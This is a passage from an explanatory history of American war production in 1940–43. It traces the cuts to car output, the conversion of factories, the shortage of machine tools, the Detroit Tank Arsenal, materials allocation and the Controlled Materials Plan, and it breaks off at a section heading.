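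Some of the caution was a choice, however. On 9 July 1941 Roosevelt asked for a rapid increase in tank production, limited only by what industry could make. Sidney Hillman, who ran OPM jointly with Knudsen, and its production director, John Biggers, replied that industry could make more tanks than planned, but only with "undesirable dislocations". Critics had grounds for suspicion, because OPM had decided in January 1941 that its staff could keep their company positions and salaries, after Biggers disclosed his continuing ties to a glass manufacturer. That decision made OPM's restraint harder to defend, though it does not show that Biggers favoured business in any particular case.

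### From a 20 per cent cut to a full stop

In January 1941 OPM's council decided against any general cut in car production for the first half of the year. On 17 April Knudsen announced that carmakers had agreed to reduce output by 20 per cent. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler accepted a cut of 21.5 per cent and medium-sized companies 15 per cent, while small ones were exempt. Wanek describes this as a six-month measure, but according to OPM's minutes it covered the whole model year, from August 1941 to July 1942.

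The companies gave up little in the cut, because the industry had been on course for its second-best year ever. According to Time's *Autos Quotas in Detroit*, the new quota was still higher than production in all but six years of the industry's history. It was also about two-thirds higher than 1938 production.

The Office of Price Administration and Civilian Supply (OPACS), under Leon Henderson, wanted a much deeper cut. On 20 July it announced a 50 per cent reduction without consulting OPM, which was holding its own talks with managers and unions. The government's bulletin described the OPACS programme as tentative, though Wanek calls it mandatory. Henderson's office argued that materials were already so short, many civilian manufacturers would soon have to close whether or not their products were essential. It preferred planned cuts in industries where they would do least harm.

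Roosevelt had not yet signed an order dividing authority between the two agencies. The agencies agreed on a joint programme in August, and Knudsen and Henderson presented it to 18 manufacturers. One manufacturer asked whether a quota came with a guarantee of enough materials to fill it, according to Time.

| Date of decision | Period | Reduction | Output allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 April 1941 | August 1941 to July 1942 | 20 per cent | 4.22 million cars and trucks |
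| 20 July 1941 (OPACS) | August 1941 to July 1942 | About 20 per cent to October, then 50 per cent | 2.4 million cars and light trucks |
| 21 August 1941 | August 1941 to July 1942 | 26.5 per cent for four months; 43 or 50 per cent for the year | 2.15 million vehicles |
| Later in 1941 | January 1942 | At least 51 per cent | Not stated |
| January 1942 | From 2 February 1942 | Complete stop | No cars or light trucks |

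Accounts differ on how much the August order cut car production over the full year. Time and a wire report of the day, *U.S. Curtails Output of Cars*, put the cut at 50 per cent, as did Carlyle Sitterson in his 1944 study of the car industry for the War Production Board. According to Wanek, the board's official history and Hyde both put it at 43 per cent. Reports from the week of the order support the higher figure, but the official historians may have counted different vehicles or used a later revision. Under either figure, the companies could still make at least half as many cars as in a near-record year.

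Pearl Harbor ended the argument. On 1 January 1942 OPM froze all sales of new cars, including cars already ordered. Henderson's agency, by then called the Office of Price Administration, told the companies that their January quota would be the last, according to Time. Roosevelt created the War Production Board on 16 January, and the board confirmed the stop at its first meeting. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, prohibited the production of cars and light trucks after 2 February. The government had originally set the ban for 15 January but postponed it after more than 400 car dealers met the House Small Business Committee, according to Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942).

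The declaration of war and the emergency powers that Congress granted in December probably contributed more to the stop than the change of agency did. Historians often attribute it to the new board's greater authority, but before the change OPM, supposedly too weak to act, had already frozen sales, and Henderson's agency had announced the last quota.

### How quickly the industry responded

In 1940 only 8 per cent of the car industry's workers were on defence production, a figure Wanek takes from Sitterson. The industry employed about 516,000 people, so that was roughly 41,000 workers. Defence work grew by 46 per cent in the first two months after car production stopped. By July 1942 an estimated 95.1 per cent of the industry was on war production.

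The claim that Detroit converted in months is based on these figures. It took about six months to get from the last cars to 95 per cent. But it took about 25 months counting from the fall of France in June 1940, which turned American rearmament into a mass-production programme, and 15 months counting from the April 1941 agreement to reduce car output.

The three figures also measure different things, so they do not form a series. The first is a share of workers, the second is a rate of growth, and the third is a share of "the industry", which could mean companies, workers or output.

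Defence work grew by 46 per cent in those two months, a pace that would double it in under four months. But about 68 per cent of the defence work under way at the end of that period (100 ÷ 146) was already under way when car production stopped. Companies had been preparing for much of the rest too, in some cases since 1940.

The 95 per cent figure is even weaker evidence of speed, because the ban on cars would have raised it whether or not arms production increased. Suppose a company has 20 workers making guns and 80 making cars. If it stops making cars and dismisses the 80, the share of its workers on defence rises from 20 to 100 per cent, although it makes no more guns.

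Something like this happened in early 1942, when the halt in car production put some 450,000 car workers out of work, according to Time. Many would have returned as military production expanded, so by July the share probably also reflected considerable real growth. The evidence supports the narrower claim that companies already preparing for war work could expand it rapidly once they stopped making cars.

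### Would earlier compulsion have helped?

Several people inside the government thought the companies should be doing more. In May 1941 Paul Holden, an industrial adviser to OPM, complained that the defence programme was getting far too little benefit from the car industry's production talent. In letters of 9 July, Roosevelt urged OPM to turn factories making consumer goods over to defence. He accepted that there would be some delay and that the government would have to bear part of the cost.

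Critics have been harsher about the companies. After Pearl Harbor, Alvan Macauley, the chairman of Packard and president of the manufacturers' association, declared that the industry was in the war "all the way". Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II* calls this disingenuous because executives had been reluctant to give up the boom of 1941. The Office for Emergency Management's wartime booklet *Conversion* warned that thousands of soldiers would die if the country waited for special-purpose plants instead of converting existing ones. If that was right once the country was at war, it is hard to see why the same factories were unsuitable a year earlier.

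Knudsen's defenders reply that an order could not create the missing contracts, tools or skills. A book review in Financial History (2012) credits him with building a network of contractors and subcontractors that could sustain production over a long war, which mattered more than delivering a set number of tanks by a set date. Others doubted that Detroit had much capacity to commandeer. The union leader Walter Reuther proposed using the car industry's spare capacity to make 500 planes a day. One objection in *Debate; Reuther Plan* was that Detroit lacked certain essential machine tools and skills in late 1940.

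Events after the stop partly support the defenders. In January 1942 Hillman proposed paying displaced workers 60 per cent of their earnings, to a maximum of $24 a week, for up to six months, to keep them in their home towns until war orders arrived. That same month, OPM's new production director, W. H. Harrison, was still asking for help listing military products that had no manufacturer. Even with the country at war, officials expected a gap between the last cars and the first military jobs. An equally sudden stop in 1940, when fewer contracts had been signed and fewer machines ordered, would probably have left more workers idle for longer.

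Stopping car production earlier would also have freed factory space for only part of the programme, since the car companies planned to do 38 per cent of their defence work in converted facilities. It could have released workers, engineers and materials for the rest, but new plants still waiting for machine tools would not have opened any sooner.

The stronger case is for compelling companies to prepare earlier while they continued to make cars. In the summer of 1940 the government could have required them to accept contracts, study the drawings, plan production and order tools. Production could not start until these steps were done, and none of them required an empty factory. Starting them earlier could have saved perhaps 15 months at most, the time between Roosevelt's call for planes and the first mandatory cut in car production. The real saving would have been smaller, because some companies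 started preparing in 1940 anyway and the services had not decided what they needed.

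## Buildings and machine tools

Car companies that accepted military contracts had to work out how much of their existing factories they could use. They could use nearly everything for trucks, but said they could use very little for tanks and bombers. They argued about this with union leaders, officials and machine-tool makers from late 1940 until after Pearl Harbor.

### What a car factory could contribute

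Wanek reports that car makers considered many of their factories unsuitable for large military equipment, which needed enormous reinforced buildings. This concern was reasonable for tanks, since the M3 weighed 30 tons, according to Bos and Talbot (2001) in *Enough and On Time*, a history of the Detroit Tank Arsenal. That was roughly twenty times the weight of a car, so a car factory's floor might not support a line of tanks. Tank assembly also needed headroom and a strong building frame for overhead cranes, which at the arsenal lifted eight-ton transmissions into the tanks.

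Aircraft take up a lot of room for their weight, and a bomber's wing would not fit between columns spaced for car bodies. In October 1940 the Air Corps judged that car factories lacked the space and clearances for large-scale aircraft assembly and would need extensive alterations.

These limits mattered mostly for final assembly. A company could make bomber or tank parts in an ordinary car factory and send them elsewhere, provided it had the right machines in the right order. Car makers arranged their machines in the sequence each part required, so switching to a part with different operations meant moving the machines, their power supply and their conveyors. It usually meant adding machines too, since an aircraft-engine part such as the connecting rod could need almost four times as many operations as its car equivalent.

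Whether a machine could be reused for war production depended largely on how specialised it was. A general-purpose lathe that is big and accurate enough can turn a shaft for a car or an aircraft engine. But car makers had cut costs by using special-purpose machines, such as a drill with dozens of spindles that made all the holes in one face of an engine block at once. Such a drill is very fast, but if the holes need to be in different places, it needs expensive rebuilding or is useless. The most efficient car factories therefore had some of the equipment that was hardest to reuse.

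Small companies with simpler equipment could sometimes change products easily. *Converting Industry* (1942) mentions a maker of orange squeezers that switched to gauges and a maker of hair curlers that switched to clamps for aircraft. These new products were small and simple, so the examples are a poor guide to how a car company would manage with a complete engine.

### The Reuther plan and the convertibility estimates

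In December 1940, Walter Reuther, who ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, presented a plan for car makers to build 500 fighter planes a day without cutting their normal output. He explained in an NBC broadcast, preserved in *Speeches; Aircraft Production* (1940), that the industry worked at only half of its maximum capacity over the year, and he believed the other half could make aircraft. The industry's tool and die makers were also partly idle, so they could make the new equipment.

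Reuther wanted the companies to pool their machine tools, so that one company could use another's idle machines. A board that included union representatives would run the programme. According to *Labour's Plan to Build Planes*, a newspaper report of the broadcast, he promised that after six months there would be enough planes to "swamp the Luftwaffe".

Reuther's figure of 500 fighters a day was far too high. At that rate, the car industry would have made about 15,000 fighters a month, while the whole American aircraft industry never made much more than 9,000 planes in a month, even in 1944. Fighters were lighter than the average plane of 1944, so the gap would be smaller by weight, but Reuther proposed to do this with spare capacity and in a few months.

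*The Army Air Forces in World War II* considers the choice of fighters the main weakness of Reuther's plan. By late 1940 the air forces were short of bombers, but they already had enough capacity for fighters or could easily get it. Reuther argued that the industry could make bombers instead, in smaller numbers, but the proposal for 500 fighters a day had caught the public's attention. Car executives thought the plan technically unsound and disliked unions taking part in management. Without their cooperation, Reuther's supporters could not work out the details, and the government had dropped the plan by the end of January 1941.

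The plan did force people to estimate how much of the car industry's equipment could be converted. The car companies said that only 10 or 15 per cent of their machine tools could make munitions, while union leaders and the machine-tool industry put the figure at 50 per cent. Wanek gives a similar range, 15 to 50 per cent, for the share of plant capacity that the industry could adapt. The toolmakers' estimate deserves some weight because it seems to go against their interest. The more old machines a car company could reuse, the fewer new ones it had to buy. But the toolmakers already had more orders than they could fill, so they may not have minded losing a few.

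By June 1942 about 66 per cent of the industry's machine tools were on war work. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that the companies, even if sincere, had tended to minimise the possibilities of conversion. That is probably right, though the 66 per cent may overstate how many of the old machines were usable, because the count may include machines that companies had bought for war work. A company that started with 100 machines, converted half of them and bought another 50 would have 100 of its 150 machines, or 67 per cent, on war work.

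The Truman Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the defence programme, noted that the companies revised their view of what their factories could do only after the cuts had made it impossible to go on making cars. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, told the committee that the companies had early on supplied inaccurate data about whether their factories could be converted, and implied that more of the industry could have converted with better figures. Wanek found no direct evidence that the companies had done this deliberately. An engineer asked which machines can make munitions will answer differently once the car line has stopped, because only then is there a reason to try the machines that are harder to convert.

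The dispute continued after conversion began. In March 1942 Reuther and Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, publicly debated whether the industry had converted as fast as it could, according to a press cutting in *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* (1942).

There was also an argument for waiting, even if the machines were convertible. In October 1940 the Air Corps expected new aircraft assembly plants to take as long as 20 months to build. Converting car factories to make parts for those plants would take much less time, so the Air Corps saw no great reason to hurry. This reasoning depended on conversion being quick, and in May 1942 the president of North American Aviation complained that the car industry was a bottleneck in aircraft parts and subassemblies. He was not a neutral observer, since aircraft companies feared the car makers as future competitors.

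### New plants at the government's expense

When William Knudsen asked car makers to help build bombers in October 1940, he wanted them to use the factories and tools they already had. According to General Oliver Echols of the Air Corps, the government and the industry were to pay for new facilities only if absolutely necessary. Within months the larger companies were insisting on new plants and machinery. Echols was disturbed that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler were not subcontracting work to weaker companies, such as Willys-Overland and Graham-Paige, which had idle factories and machines.

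In January 1941 the Office of Production Management decided not to cut car production for the time being. The big car companies could then argue that they needed extra capacity for aircraft because they had to keep making cars. Since no company would convert alone, officials felt obliged to pay for the new factories the companies wanted. By October 1941 these factories were to do 62 per cent of the car companies' defence work.

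The government financed new plants in several ways, which differed in who would own the factory afterwards. A company that wanted to own its plant from the start could borrow from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender. Under an emergency plant facilities contract, the company borrowed from a bank or the government to build the plant. The government repaid the full cost in at most five annual instalments, then took ownership unless the company chose to buy the plant.

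Most often, however, the government paid for the plant and leased it to a company, usually through the Defense Plant Corporation, a subsidiary of the same lender. In these government-owned, contractor-operated plants, the company supplied the managers, engineers and workers and ran the factory for a fixed fee, and the government got the property back at the end of the lease. Wanek says the corporation imposed little red tape, which helped contractors build quickly. Of the $1.53 billion it committed to War Department plants, $767 million went to projects for car makers.

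The government provided 89 per cent of the $3.84 billion invested in plants for the aircraft programme from 1940 to 1945. About 61 per cent of the money spent under the Army Air Forces' supervision went on machinery and equipment, and 35 per cent on constructing and altering buildings. A company that moved into an existing building therefore avoided only the smaller part of the cost.

Building new plants solved the problems of floor strength and headroom and let companies keep making cars. But it made the shortage of machine tools worse, because new buildings were empty, while converted car factories already had at least some machines suitable for war work.

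### Why machine tools were scarce

Mason Britton, a former publisher of the trade magazine American Machinist, worked out the priorities for allocating machine tools. According to the magazine, he found that government officials were convinced the country needed new plants but generally didn't realize the buildings would be worthless without machine tools.

In 1940, about 200 businesses with an average of fewer than 100 employees each made most of the country's machine tools. That implies at most 20,000 workers, compared with more than 500,000 in the car industry. These employment figures probably describe the industry before the boom. Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* reports the trade association's estimate that the industry's output in 1940 was $450 million, three times the normal level. With 20,000 workers, that would be $22,500 each, almost four times the output per car worker. The normal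 level of $150 million would give a much more plausible $7,500 each.

These companies then received orders from almost every industry at once. Time reported that even before the American programme, exports had risen from the usual 20 or 25 per cent of machine-tool output to nearly half, mainly for arms and aircraft factories in Europe. The American services were also buying heavily, and car makers were competing with rearmament for the same machines by placing large orders for their annual model change, this time for 1941.

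The toolmakers were reluctant to expand because they feared going bankrupt if orders stopped and left them with unused capacity. They also avoided building machines for stock. A buyer could cancel an order, and the maker might not find another customer for a specialised machine.

The sequence of contracts added to the delay. Manufacturers typically ordered tools only after settling the main contract for the weapon, by which time they needed the machines immediately. The six to twelve months of lead time therefore came on top of the time spent negotiating. A manufacturer that negotiated for four months and then waited ten months for its machines would receive them 14 months after the talks began. Ordering them at the outset would have saved four months, but would have left it with the machines and no weapon contract if the talks had failed.

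Some companies responded to the shortage by hoarding machines, leaving them idle or using them for less urgent work while other factories went without. This was sensible for each company, since replacing a machine might take a year. But hoarding led other factories to order new machines, which lengthened the toolmakers' queue and gave every company more reason to hoard.

Toolmakers could not expand quickly because they needed machine tools themselves. Making a lathe takes a planing machine for its heavy iron bed and other machines to cut and grind its gears and spindle. *Production Goes to War*, a wartime pamphlet, gives the example of the boring mill, a large machine that cut the ring on which a tank's turret turned. It had to work to within two-thousandths of an inch, and building it took longer than the steps that followed.

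A toolmaker could install some of its own output in its workshop, but it then had fewer machines to sell. Suppose it has 100 machines, and each one makes two more a year (the numbers are invented). If it sells everything, it delivers 200 machines in the first year and 200 in the second. If it keeps 50 from the first year, it delivers 150 that year and 300 the next. Customers get more machines over the two years but fewer in the first, when they need them most. If orders then stop, the toolmaker is left with 150 machines instead of 100.

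### How the shortage eased

The Defense Plant Corporation dealt with the toolmakers' fear of cancellation by ordering machines before any particular factory needed them. Toolmakers could be sure of a buyer, and contractors could later get machines from the corporation's pool instead of joining the queue. The corporation's first large order, in May 1941, was for $235 million. Its orders peaked in 1942 at $1.36 billion, about nine-tenths of the industry's expected output that year.

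A pool works best for standard machines, because nobody can order special-purpose machines, jigs or fixtures before knowing what part they are for. In the first section's invented engine job, even immediate delivery from a pool would have saved only four months, because the company would still have had to wait for its jigs.

The figures that Time published show how much output grew.

| Year | Machine-tool output | Multiplier |
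|---|---|---|
| Normal year | About $150 million | |
| 1940 | $450 million | |
| 1941 | $775 million | 1.7 |
| 1942 (expected) | $1,500 million | 1.9 |

These are dollar values, so any rise in prices would exaggerate the growth. Even so, tool output grew more slowly than aircraft output, which more than tripled by weight in both 1941 and 1942. Weapons output could grow faster partly because machine tools last for years, so the machines delivered in 1942 added to those from 1940 and 1941. American Machinist puts the peak of tool production in 1942 and reports that the industry made more machine tools between 1940 and 1943 than in the previous four decades.

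Officials also searched for existing machines. Before the war the armed services had surveyed some 20,000 factories and earmarked about half of them for munitions. But their estimates of military needs changed so quickly that a survey was often out of date by the time they finished it. Later the Army's Ordnance Department, which bought tanks and guns, set up a panel in each of its districts to look for underused machines. Hoarding made this harder, because a company that expected to need a machine had little reason to report it as idle.

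Subcontracting put idle machines to work without moving them. *Defense has the right of way on automotive production lines*, an account from the rearmament period, reports that Studebaker passed 60 per cent of a $33.6 million aircraft-engine order to other firms and kept the rest for three new plants. Packard relied on 70 suppliers for the Merlin. By July 1943 more than 22,000 companies were working on the car industry's defence contracts, many of them small businesses making components. Subcontracting also required more coordination, because one late supplier can stop a factory that depends on 70.

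Officials were noticing surplus machine tools by 1942, and by the middle of 1943 the surplus was substantial. Yet late in 1943 Chrysler's Dodge engine plant in Chicago still lacked a quarter of its 7,000 machines. A country could have too many lathes and still be short of a particular grinding machine. Ford alone had to design 8,128 new machine tools to make aircraft engines, and surplus machines from elsewhere could not replace these. Total machine tool output is therefore a poor guide to whether a given factory could start production.

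### The Detroit Tank Arsenal

Chrysler's tank factory, north of Detroit, shows how these steps fitted together. In 1940 the Army first looked to locomotive makers for its tanks because they were used to heavy metalwork. But they built only a few specialised machines at a time, and Knudsen wanted a company that knew mass production, so he turned to K. T. Keller, the president of Chrysler. Chrysler had idle space in its plants but preferred to save it for cars, and both men wanted a separate factory.

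Before they had a contract, Chrysler's engineers collected the drawings of the M2A1 tank from the Army's arsenal at Rock Island, Illinois, and built a full-size wooden model in four and a half weeks. Under the contract, the Army paid $21 million to build and equip the factory, and Chrysler ran it and charged $33,500 per tank. Bos and Talbot call the factory the first government-owned, contractor-operated plant in the country.

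The dates of construction in the table come from their account, and the monthly shipments come from *Chrysler Shipments of War Products*.

| Date | Event | Months from contract |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August 1940 | Army and Chrysler sign the contract | 0 |
| 11 September 1940 | Ground preparation starts | 1 |
| November 1940 | Steel frame starts to go up | 3 |
| Late January 1941 | Workers start moving in heavy machinery | 5.5 |
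| 11 April 1941 | The first tank moves under its own power | 8 |
| July 1941 | First shipments: 7 tanks | 11 |
| December 1941 | 237 tanks shipped | 16 |
| January 1942 | 300 tanks shipped | 17 |
| December 1942 | 896 tanks shipped | 28 |

The plant finished its first tank sooner than planned. *American Tanks*, a newspaper report from the day of the contract, predicted that operations would begin within 13 months. But the first tank was a pilot, built to test the design, and regular shipments began three months later. The plant had 230 hourly workers when it finished the pilot, compared with almost 5,400 late in 1942.

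The date when the arsenal reached its full rate is less clear. Wanek describes it as fully operational in early 1942, when it was shipping 300 tanks a month, but by December it was shipping three times as many. Builders started on a second assembly bay in March 1942, so the increase came from a larger factory as well as a better-run one. A forecaster could reasonably put the time from contract to full output at either 17 or 28 months. Production dipped to 200 tanks in August 1942, shortly after the M4 replaced the M3.

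The building does not seem to have held the project up for long. Workers moved the machinery in before the last wall was up, and for several weeks a steam locomotive heated the factory because its power plant was unfinished. Design may have been a bigger constraint at first. Before production began, the Army decided the M2A1 was obsolete, so engineers had to develop the M3 while the factory went up. They could not finish planning how to make a part until they had its drawings.

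The plant's layout called for over 1,000 machine tools and 8,500 jigs and fixtures. The first machines arrived within five and a half months of the contract, slightly faster than usual, perhaps because Chrysler had ordered early. But Keller recalled in 1948 that the value of the plant's priorities for machine tools had "quickly melted away", and that the plant never had all the machines and equipment its schedules required. The Ordnance Department also ranked below the Navy and the Air Corps in the queue for tools.

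Keller's account supports the view that machine tools determined the pace once the pilot tank was finished. But he also blamed material shortages, design changes and sudden changes in the Army's orders, and he was defending his company's record. Nobody seems to have measured how much delay each of these caused.

Using Chrysler's idle space instead of a new building could have saved at most the five and a half months before the machinery began to arrive. The real saving would probably have been much smaller, because the company would still have needed the M3 drawings and most of the same machines and fixtures.

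The Dodge engine plant in Chicago took much longer. Chrysler agreed to build it after Pearl Harbor, shipped its first 15 engines in January 1944, about two years later, and did not pass 1,000 a month until November. Chrysler also ran the tank arsenal, which needed 1,000 machine tools, compared with 7,000 for the Chicago plant, and began regular shipments in less than half the time. The Chicago plant was also far larger and made a more complicated product, so the tools cannot account for the whole difference.

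## Materials and bought-in parts

A factory with its machines installed and its workers trained could still stop for lack of one part. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of the war agencies, estimates that scores and perhaps hundreds of American production lines shut down briefly in the summer and autumn of 1942 because materials had stopped arriving.

A weapon needs its parts in fixed proportions, so the scarcest part sets the output:

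finished units = the smallest value of (stock of a part ÷ number of that part per unit)

A plant with engines for 300 tanks, armour for 280 and tracks for 150 can finish only 150 tanks. The spare engines and armour contain steel that another factory may need. In October 1942 the Planning Committee of the War Production Board (WPB) reported the same imbalance across the war programme. Output of some easy items was well above schedule, while output of the harder items needed with them was well behind. HistoryNet mentions aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches.

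### What ran short

Alloy steel contains small amounts of other metals, such as nickel, that make it stronger or tougher. Nine-tenths of a tank's components used such high-grade steel, according to Wanek. The car industry also used a lot of nickel, and took 18 per cent of the country's steel in 1939. As cuts in car production approached in 1941, the companies tried to build more cars first and the steelmakers hurried to supply them, so the delay in making the cuts used up metal as well as time.

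Aircraft factories needed aluminium, and ammunition makers needed copper. Aluminium production tripled between 1941 and 1943, after government contracts let Alcoa, the main producer, build new plants at little risk, according to *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996). But factories also needed the metal in a usable form. Charles Wilson, the president of General Electric (not his namesake at General Motors), supervised production at the WPB from September 1942. He reportedly complained that the raw aluminium came in sizes and shapes that factories could not turn into extrusions, the long shaped sections used in aircraft.

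For many programmes, parts bought from other companies were scarcer than metal. A shipyard might have enough steel for every ship due in a quarter but too few valves or motors. Aircraft assembly plants depended on other factories for engines and propellers. Many of these components had parts of their own, so a late bearing could delay a pump and therefore a ship.

The same kinds of valve and pump went into warships, chemical plants and farm machinery, so a shortage in one programme quickly affected others. The armed services worsened the shortages by underestimating how many parts they needed and often ordering too late for the makers to expand. Some officers then asked for too many parts too soon, partly to encourage production.

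### The tank tracks of November 1942

The most striking shortage was of steel tank track, which reportedly delayed over 10,000 tanks, a figure Wanek takes from Thomson and Mayo's official history of the Ordnance Department. The figure is hard to reconcile with the production totals if it means tanks that were complete except for their tracks. American factories built about 2,080 tanks a month in 1942, so 10,000 would be almost five months' output. If the factories had finished them all in 1943, those tanks would have been a third of that year's production.

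The figure more likely measures how far deliveries had fallen behind schedule. Some schedules were unrealistic, since production for the year ended 20,000 short of Roosevelt's original goal of 45,000. The largest plant, the Detroit Tank Arsenal, shipped 896 tanks in December, so the shortage did not stop it for long. It is reasonable to conclude that track was seriously short that autumn, but not that 10,000 nearly finished tanks were standing in factory yards.

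The tank builders may have lacked finished track or a particular grade of steel, rather than steel in general. A headline in a steel trade weekly on 16 November 1942 described the steel supply as "Definitely Easier" (Penton Publishing, 1942).

The late tanks may also have mattered less than their number suggests. *U.S. War Production*, a newspaper report datelined 24 November, describes a joint decision by the Army, the Navy and the WPB to cut tank production sharply and use the materials for aircraft and ships. Large reserves of weapons had built up because there were too few ships to carry them. Some of the late tanks would probably have joined these reserves if they had been built on time.

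### Priority ratings

At first the government shared out scarce goods mainly by priority ratings. Officials rated each contract A, B or C, with ten grades in each class, and a manufacturer had to fill an A-1 order before an A-2 order. But officials could avoid blame for late projects by rating everything A-1. Prime contractors, the companies that dealt directly with the government, could also rate their orders to suppliers, and they too preferred A-1. The rating soon became little more than what Landon-Lane and Rockoff call a "hunting license" for materials.

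In November 1941 officials split the A-1 rating into ten grades, and later added higher ratings, up to AAA. But in the winter of 1942–43 some parts makers still had more AA-1 orders than they could fill at once, and had to fill them in order of arrival. The Navy could then receive electrical equipment for ships it would not launch for another year, while the Army waited for something it needed urgently.

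A rating sets an order's place in the queue but doesn't limit how much material the order can take. In an invented example, a mill makes 100 tons of steel a month. Each tank needs 6 tons. Each ship needs 8 tons, 6 for the hull and 2 for valves made by another company. The Army wants ten tanks and the Navy wants ten ships. All the orders have the top rating and reach the mill in the sequence shown.

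| Order | Steel wanted | Steel received under ratings | Steel received under quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 60 tons | 60 tons | 36 tons |
| Ship hulls | 60 tons | 40 tons | 48 tons |
| Ship valves | 20 tons | None | 16 tons |
| Finished products | 10 tanks, 10 ships | 10 tanks, no ships | 6 tanks, 8 ships |

Under ratings, the Navy gets 40 tons of hull steel but completes no ships. If the government sets quotas instead, it gives the Army 36 tons and the Navy 64, which the Navy divides between hulls and valves in the proportion its ships need.

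Ratings would have worked in this example if the ships alone had been rated A-1. The mill would have supplied all ten ships and had 20 tons left, enough for three tanks. Ratings fail once orders in the top class exceed the supply. Quotas avoid that problem, but somebody has to know the supply and how much each product needs, and then choose between ships and tanks.

Branches of the War Production Board also began to ration individual materials independently, so a factory could get its copper but not the steel that went with it.

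### The Production Requirements Plan

The WPB tried to fix this by considering all of a factory's needs together. Under the Production Requirements Plan, a manufacturer reported its contracts and their ratings, its stocks, and the materials it would need. The WPB added up the requests, compared the total with the supply, and told each factory how much it could buy. The government tested the plan from December 1941 and made it compulsory for about 10,000 of the larger war contractors from October 1942.

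The plan prevented prime contractors from handing out ratings for materials as they liked, and the reports showed large excess stocks. But officials in Washington had to judge how much of a long list of metals and chemicals thousands of factories needed. Landon-Lane and Rockoff, drawing on a 1949 study by Novick, Anshen and Truppner, attribute the plan's failure to a staff that was too small and had too little time to get organised, and to opposition within the WPB. Some large industrialists and the Army's supply branch also attacked the plan as unworkable.

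The WPB was also dividing up materials for contracts it had not written. According to *Defensive War*, an earlier part of the Bureau of the Budget's history, its chairman, Donald Nelson, left contracting to the armed services because he thought that taking it over would slow production, which had already reached $2.2 billion a month by January 1942. His fear was reasonable, but his decision let the services keep placing orders whether or not there was enough metal to fill them.

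### The feasibility dispute

No way of dividing up the steel could supply a programme that needed more than the country had. Simon Kuznets, an economist at the War Production Board, raised this problem in a memo in March 1942. The minutes of the board's Planning Committee, which Robert Nathan chaired, list Kuznets as head of its research section. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) describes how the two men tested the military programmes against the country's gross national product and labour force.

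In January 1942 the services' programmes for the year came to about $60 billion, though the list was incomplete. The WPB estimated that at most $40 billion was feasible. For 1943 the programmes came to $115 billion, about $45 billion too much. The Army's own supply programme for 1942, which made up well over half of war production, changed four times after February:

| Date | Army supply programme for 1942 |
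|---|---|
| 1 February | $62 billion |
| 6 April | $45 billion |
| 29 May | $38 billion |
| 1 September | $40 billion |
| 12 November | $31 billion |

The last figure was close to what industry actually produced.

The Planning Committee set out its case in a thick report in September, and Nathan presented it to the board on 6 October. General Brehon Somervell, who ran Army supply, was furious, according to HistoryNet. Admiral Robinson, the Navy's head of procurement, and Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, supported him. Stacy May, the WPB's chief statistician, supported Kuznets and Nathan, according to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book about the dispute.

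The WPB accepted, up to a point, the argument that high goals encouraged everyone to produce as much as possible. But it argued that impossible goals threw production out of balance and gave companies an excuse to build plants the country did not need. It had good evidence. Some supply officers were trying to finish goods in 1942 that would sit in storage for two years. Some shipyards held steel they would not be able to use for another 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships.

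After two weeks the military conceded that its goals should not be far above the estimated maximum. Nelson, with Roosevelt's backing, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the whole programme. The economists had been too cautious, since actual production in 1942 was roughly $44 billion, about 10 per cent above their maximum. But the services' January total was much further off, at 36 per cent above actual production.

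The final aircraft schedules were more realistic too. The schedules for 1942 ranged from 69,000 planes down to 47,000, and those for 1943 rose from 88,000 to 109,000 before falling to 86,000. Output in both years came very close to the lowest schedule. This is only weak evidence of good forecasting, because planners revising a schedule late in the year already know most of the result.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

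The compromise also included a new system for dividing up metals. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had run the Army-Navy Munitions Board, joined the WPB in September 1942. He combined ideas from the British system of steel allocation, the car industry's engineers and the armed services. Nelson announced the result, the Controlled Materials Plan, on 2 November, as the Office of War Information's *Victory* (1942) reported. The plan covered only steel, copper and aluminium, and worked like this:

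1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Navy or the War Department, estimated how much of each metal its programmes needed.
2. The WPB compared the requests with the expected supply and allotted each agency a quantity for the quarter.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided its allotment among its prime contractors.
4. Each allotment carried a number that served as a ration ticket. Contractors passed it to their suppliers, who passed it on until it reached a mill.
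5. The mill filled the order and reported its shipments to the WPB.

Companies that made common parts for many customers got their allotments directly from the WPB. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

Nearly every weapon contained at least one of these metals, so the WPB expected that limiting them would limit demand for everything else. The WPB no longer had to assess every contractor's needs, because the agencies and contractors made most of the detailed decisions. Landon-Lane and Rockoff therefore see the plan as a retreat from detailed central control, although historians have often called it the triumph of central planning.

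The plan started partially on 1 April 1943 and fully on 1 July (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). Eberstadt's papers suggest that the WPB took so long because it struggled to find experienced people willing to work in Washington.

The figures for the last quarter of 1943 show the system at work.

| Metal | Requested by agencies | Supply | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to prime contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
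| Carbon steel, million short tons | 19.6 | 15.4 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Alloy steel, million short tons | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Copper, million pounds | 450 | 345 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium, million pounds | 803 | 782 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies asked for 27 per cent more carbon steel than was available, partly because they expected the WPB to cut their requests. The WPB also allotted more steel than was available, possibly to press the mills to produce as much as they could.

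Metal quotas did nothing to ensure that valves or motors went where factories needed them most. In February 1943 the WPB began to control the production schedules of scarce parts. Customers needed its permission to order the scarcest ones, and it could choose the factory that made them. In June it added a voluntary scheme that traced each part along the chain of contracts to the ship, tank or rubber plant it was for. It made the scheme compulsory in September but had to simplify it in February 1944 because the paperwork was unmanageable.

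### How much the plan contributed

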